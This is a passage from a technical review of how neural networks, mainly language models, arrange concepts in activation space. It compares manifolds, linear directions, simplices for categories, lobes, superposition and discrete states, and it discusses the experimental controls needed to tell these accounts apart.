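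A stratified space is a set made of pieces with different dimensions. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) found signs of one in a network trained to play a game, with higher dimensions near goals and in complex situations where the network's choice of action seemed uncertain. In response to the token results, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that each small neighbourhood lies close to a manifold.

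The test also covers only the input to the first layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) points this out and models the later layers as smooth manifolds, with an estimated 15 to 22 dimensions in six small models. A low dimension does not establish smoothness, because a stratified space can also have few dimensions. Robinson and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, irregularities among the embeddings carry through to the output of almost any transformer. They expect prompts containing tokens that fail the test to give less stable answers, but did not measure this.

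Researchers could apply the same counting method to activations for a single concept. If the activations lay on a continuous curve, the number of neighbours within a given distance would grow steadily as that distance increased. If they formed seven tight clusters, the number would stay flat and then jump. The distances would have to be larger than the scatter from other features but small compared with the bends in the curve. Without such tests, a strict manifold remains a working assumption, as Bhalla and colleagues call it.

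### Controls for a convincing study

No single control catches all of these errors:

| Control | Error it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The fitting method creates the shape | Arches from gradual drift |
| Plots of single activations | Averages pass through empty regions | Curves that the network does not use |
| Values left out of the fit | The order does not extend to new values | Blends of neighbouring values, if the gap is narrow |
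| Intervention | The network ignores the representation | Separate points in the right order |

Shuffling the labels works best when researchers score the fit on new examples, because a flexible method can fit almost anything it has seen. Bassi and Tomar's probes identified bracket depth for at least 99% of the training tokens but only a little over half of new ones. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels for dates, the stress on held-out examples rose to between 0.81 and 0.995, close to 1, the value that results from mapping every activation to the same point.

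But shuffling also removes the tendency of neighbouring values to have similar activations, so even the arch of a random walk would pass this control. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which tested 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data, describes the choice of baseline as one of its most consequential decisions. Its weakest baseline shuffled the genes' features. Stricter ones preserved simpler patterns, such as how many neighbours each gene had, to test whether the networks had any structure beyond those patterns.

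An intervention can show where a network stores information without showing what shape the information has. Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's position in the top three components with that of a token with a different value. This reduced the accuracy of their probes at least 28 times as much as replacing random directions did. But the effect was also large for numeric magnitude, whose averages were in no clear order, so a large effect is not evidence of an ordered manifold. They also measured the effect on a probe, not on the model's output. A test could avoid both problems by steering the model to values left out of the fit, such as particular ages, and recording its answers.

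## Directions, simplices, clusters and discrete states

Many concepts have no continuous range of values that could form a curve. For example, a noun is either singular or plural, and a sparrow is a bird, not a fish. Researchers describe such concepts with other kinds of geometry, some of which also apply to continuous concepts such as dates and places.

### Directions for contrasts

The linear representation hypothesis works best for contrasts between two values, such as male and female. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three meanings of "linear":

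- **Subspace.** The differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", point in the same direction.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention.** Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

They proved how these are connected at the end of a language model. The model turns a context x into a final activation λ(x), and it has a fixed vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so

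log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all male–female word pairs differ in the same direction, that direction is also a linear probe for the contrast. A steering vector for the contrast must have a positive dot product with this direction and a dot product of zero with the directions for unrelated contrasts, such as English–French. The probe and the steering vector are the same in coordinates where unrelated contrasts are at right angles. Park, Choe and Veitch estimate these coordinates by whitening, which rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction.

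"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 contrasts in Llama 2 7B, including verb forms, countries and capitals, and translations. For all but the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words were much better aligned than those between random words. The direction computed from French–Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text. When the prompt was "Long live the", adding the male–female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

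A curve can pass the measurement and intervention tests too. Suppose the months lie on a circle, and the vector for each month's name points towards that month's position. By the formula above, the log-odds of July against January are a linear function of the activation. A probe can therefore measure them, and adding a vector shifts them by a predictable amount. But the circle fails the subspace test for "one month later", because the steps from January to February, February to March and so on back to January add up to zero, so they cannot all point in the same direction.

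The proofs also limit what we can conclude from distances and angles. If we apply an invertible linear map to the word vectors and compensate for it in the final activations, every probability stays the same. Such a map can turn a circle of evenly spaced months into an ellipse of unevenly spaced ones, but it preserves the months' order around the loop and the number of dimensions the loop spans. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

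### Simplices for categories

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so the method of paired words does not apply to it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to such concepts. Moving an activation towards "animal" should not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". This requires both words to have the same dot product with the animal vector, and the size of that dot product sets the vector's length.

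A category such as the kinds of animal is then represented by the shape whose corners are the vectors for mammal, bird, fish and so on. Three kinds make a triangle and four make a tetrahedron. In general, k kinds can make a simplex with k corners and k − 1 dimensions.

The same reasoning applies to hierarchies. Moving towards "animal" should not favour mammals over birds, so the animal vector must be at right angles to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. In three dimensions, we could have

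animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), bird = (1, 0, 1)

The vector for each kind of animal is the animal vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. The vectors for mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the animal part. If "plant" had its own direction, the vectors for kinds of plant would be similar to one another in the same way but not to those for kinds of animal.

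Simplices and curves allow different kinds of uncertainty. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a conference poster by Park, Choe and colleagues, shows that a category forms a simplex if contexts can give its values any combination of probabilities. Months on a flat circle do not meet this condition. To make January and July equally likely, the activation must be at right angles to the line between them, but then April or October is at least as likely as either. Adding faster waves to the representation helps, because January and July share a position on a wave with two cycles a year. With enough waves, the twelve months form an 11-dimensional simplex, though a plot of its two leading components can still show a circle.

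Finding a simplex therefore does not rule out a manifold. Checking the points between the corners is more informative. At the midpoint between "mammal" and "bird", a model should be about equally likely to output either, whereas at the point halfway along a curve from January to March, it should be most likely to output February.

### Do random categories form simplices too?

Park and colleagues tested their theory in Gemma 2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scaled the results so that members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out 30% scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

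They also added the vector for "animal rather than plant" to the final activation. This raised the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word changed by −0.06 on average, but many individual pairs shifted noticeably (the standard deviation was 1.2). The test also adds little to the geometric evidence, because a change after the last layer changes the log-odds by a dot product that is the same in every context.

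*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these shapes appear almost everywhere. With the same code, "joy" was at right angles to "sadness", although the two are opposites. Categories of random objects formed simplices, and so did animal categories after random numbers replaced Gemma's word vectors.

The post attributes the result to whitening and the large number of dimensions. If a model had as many dimensions as words, whitening could put every word at right angles to every other. If we then sorted the words into groups and subgroups, regardless of meaning, and averaged the words in each, the difference between a subgroup's average and its group's average would be at right angles to the group's average. Gemma has fewer dimensions than words, but random vectors in its 2,048 dimensions are still nearly at right angles, with a typical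 cosine similarity of about ±0.02.

This criticism is right about the simplices, since a few random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form one. It is weaker against two other results. High dimensionality cannot explain why a vector fitted to some animal words also picks out other animal words. Park and colleagues also anticipated the problem with groups and subgroups. They drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that a category's sample no longer contained all the words in its subcategories' samples. With shuffled word vectors, the cosine similarity between a category and its subcategory's refinement then moved to about −0.2, close to the −0.19 expected for words at right angles to one another when the category is three times as large as its subcategory. With the real vectors it stayed near 0, so they have structure that the shuffled ones lack.

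That structure does not require a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart applied the same measure to artificial embeddings in which co-occurrence decreases with distance on the family tree. The refinements were again nearly, though not exactly, at right angles to their parents. They propose that words have discrete attributes such as gender, continuous ones such as season, and positions in a hierarchy, and that each kind produces its own geometry in the embeddings.

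Park and colleagues studied only the final layer. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied earlier layers of four models. They fitted linear maps from a concept to its parent, such as from Tokyo to Japan, on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania for fitting and Asia and Africa for testing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the correct parent in 75% of cases, averaged over places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Replacing one parent's vector with another's, such as France's with Germany's at the word "Paris", made the model favour the new parent in 56% of cases, against 0.14% for random directions. In Qwen3 14B, however, the method identified the parents of organisms in 80% of cases, but replacing the vectors made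 the model favour the new parent in only 12%, so a model does not necessarily use a hierarchy that can be read from its layers.

Some of the place data came from Gurnee and Tegmark, who had fitted latitude and longitude to it, so the same cities can have positions on both a map and a tree.

### Parallelograms, lobes and scales

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), Li, Michaud and colleagues studied how large numbers of features are arranged in Gemma 2 2B at three scales. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, in which the step from man to woman is the same as the step from king to queen. Their first search among dictionary features found mostly noise.

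They then studied the model's own activations for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and capitals, and found that unrelated properties distorted the parallelograms. For example, the leading component of the earliest activations mainly tracked word length, which differs greatly between "Switzerland" and "Bern". The parallelograms became much clearer after they used linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate labelled groups. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this method can separate even arbitrary groups, so the improvement is convincing only if it holds for word pairs left out of the fit.

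At the middle scale, they grouped about 16,000 dictionary features by how often they were active within the same 256 tokens. The groups also occupied different regions, or "lobes", of activation space, one of which contained features for code and mathematics. The match between groups and regions was 954 standard deviations better than chance on one measure and 74 on another. These figures rule out chance, but they are a poor measure of how strong the match is, because with thousands of features even a weak relationship is highly significant.

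The variance of the whole cloud of features fell as a power law across successive principal components, most steeply in the middle layers. The features are therefore far from evenly spread over all directions.

Lobes are compatible with manifolds, because a lobe contains thousands of features on related subjects, while a manifold contains the values of one concept. For example, features for dates could form a loop inside a lobe for news reports. But finding a lobe is not evidence of such a loop, since features for algebra and for Python can be close together without any intermediate values between them.

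In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used pairs of opposites to build 32 directions in Llama models, each representing a scale such as soft to hard or beautiful to ugly. They then measured the position of 360 words on each scale. These positions correlated with people's ratings of the same words, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to over 0.8 depending on the scale.

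Softness comes in degrees, so these scales show that a continuous quantity can lie along a straight direction. The 32 directions overlapped. In Llama 3.2 3B, three components accounted for over 45% of the variance among them, compared with 9% if they had all been at right angles. Steering along one scale also changed the model's ratings on others. For example, steering "piano" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. This effect was larger when the two directions were more closely aligned.

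### Overlap with and without meaning

In the usual account of superposition, overlap between features is an unwanted result of limited space. *Spectral Superposition* distinguishes incidental from structural interference. Interference is incidental when unrelated features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", share dimensions because they rarely occur together. It is structural when the overlap reflects a real relationship, as between neighbouring days of the week. The spillover from beautiful to soft seems structural, since people's ratings on the two scales are also related.

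The paper illustrates its method with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. With the feature directions wᵢ as columns of a matrix W, the method uses the frame operator

F = WWᵀ = Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ

The order of the features does not affect this sum. Here F multiplies any vector in the plane by 3/2, because three features share two dimensions, and any vector along the axis by 2, because two features share one. We can use these eigenvalues to distinguish the two groups without labeling the features, whereas a list of five directions would not show the grouping directly.

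Even in this example, the eigenvalues alone could not separate the triangle from a second one in a plane of its own, because both would have the eigenvalue 3/2. Researchers cannot use F alone to distinguish structural from incidental interference either, because three unrelated, rare features can form the same triangle, as they do in toy models with independent features. They also need to know how the features are related in the data or how the network uses them.

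### Position as a set of states

Networks might also divide a continuous quantity into separate states. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, looked for this in Dora-VAE, a model that compresses 3D objects and rebuilds them. It represents each object with 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers, each corresponding to a point sampled from the object. Miao and colleagues encoded 53,000 objects and trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the vectors. On average, eight features were active at a time.

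Most of the features responded to position in stripes, typically active in one or several regions along an axis and inactive elsewhere, even though three numbers are enough to locate a point in space. Miao and colleagues then removed features in steps of 5%, using 16 features for each object, for a total of 848,000 tests. The error in the rebuilt object typically stayed almost flat at first, rose quickly over a short range, and then levelled off. The jump was sharpest for the features that affected the error most. As a feature weakened, parts of an object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding to a new position. When the researchers replaced a feature for one height with a feature for another, a cobblestone path moved to the new height and kept its shape.

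Miao and colleagues conclude that the model represents position in discrete states. They suggest that training causes this because a feature's direction changes most on inputs where the feature is strong. A feature whose strength increased gradually along an axis would learn mainly from the end where it was strongest and come to specialise in that region. This could explain why features are local, but local features can still overlap and vary smoothly, as InceptionV1's curve neurons do.

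The other evidence also fits a continuous code. The stripes may be tiles that the sparse autoencoder cut from a continuous curve. Dora-VAE also receives coordinates through a positional encoding, which in many models consists of sines and cosines of different frequencies. A feature that responds to the peaks of such a wave would be active in evenly spaced stripes. The sudden jumps may come from the output. The decoder predicts whether each point in space is inside the object, and a gradual change in the activation can flip that prediction abruptly. Weakening one feature also moves the activation in a straight line, which can make the output jump even when the values lie on a curve, as it did for the simulated car.

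Another result favours tiling. Miao and colleagues trained autoencoders on different parts of the data and compared their features. The average similarity of matched features was 0.42 with 256 features, 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. Miao and colleagues suspect that the similarity falls as the number of features grows because there are many ways to tile the same space. If the model had a fixed set of discrete positions, we would expect different autoencoders to find the same ones.

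Researchers could test whether Dora-VAE's own code is discrete by moving a point steadily through space, recording its vector before the autoencoder divides it up, and checking whether the vector changes evenly or in jumps.

### Comparing the accounts

Several of these accounts can be true of the same network, or even the same word. "January" can have its own direction, be a corner of a simplex of months, lie on a circle, and belong to a lobe of words about time. The accounts conflict only when they make different predictions about the same concept.

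| Account | Concepts it suits | Prediction about neighbouring features | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | Contrasts such as male and female, and scales such as soft to hard | Values differ only in their position along a line | Steps between successive values point in different directions |
| Simplex and orthogonal hierarchy | Categories with no natural order, such as kinds of animal | Siblings are similar because they share a parent, but have no order | The point halfway between two siblings stands for a third |
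| Parallelogram | Combinations of separate attributes, such as sex and royalty | Changing one attribute always produces the same step | The step depends on the other attribute |
| Lobe | Broad subjects, such as code and mathematics | Features active in the same documents lie in the same region | A feature's direction does not predict which features occur with it |
| Incidental interference | Unrelated features that rarely occur together | Features that overlap have nothing in common | Overlap follows meaning |
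| Discrete states | Continuous quantities that a network divides into regions | Each feature covers one or more regions, with sharp borders | Activations move at an even rate as the quantity changes |
| Feature manifold | Continuous quantities, such as dates, counts and angles | Similarity changes gradually with the distance between values | Closely spaced values leave gaps, or points between two values do not act as intermediate values |
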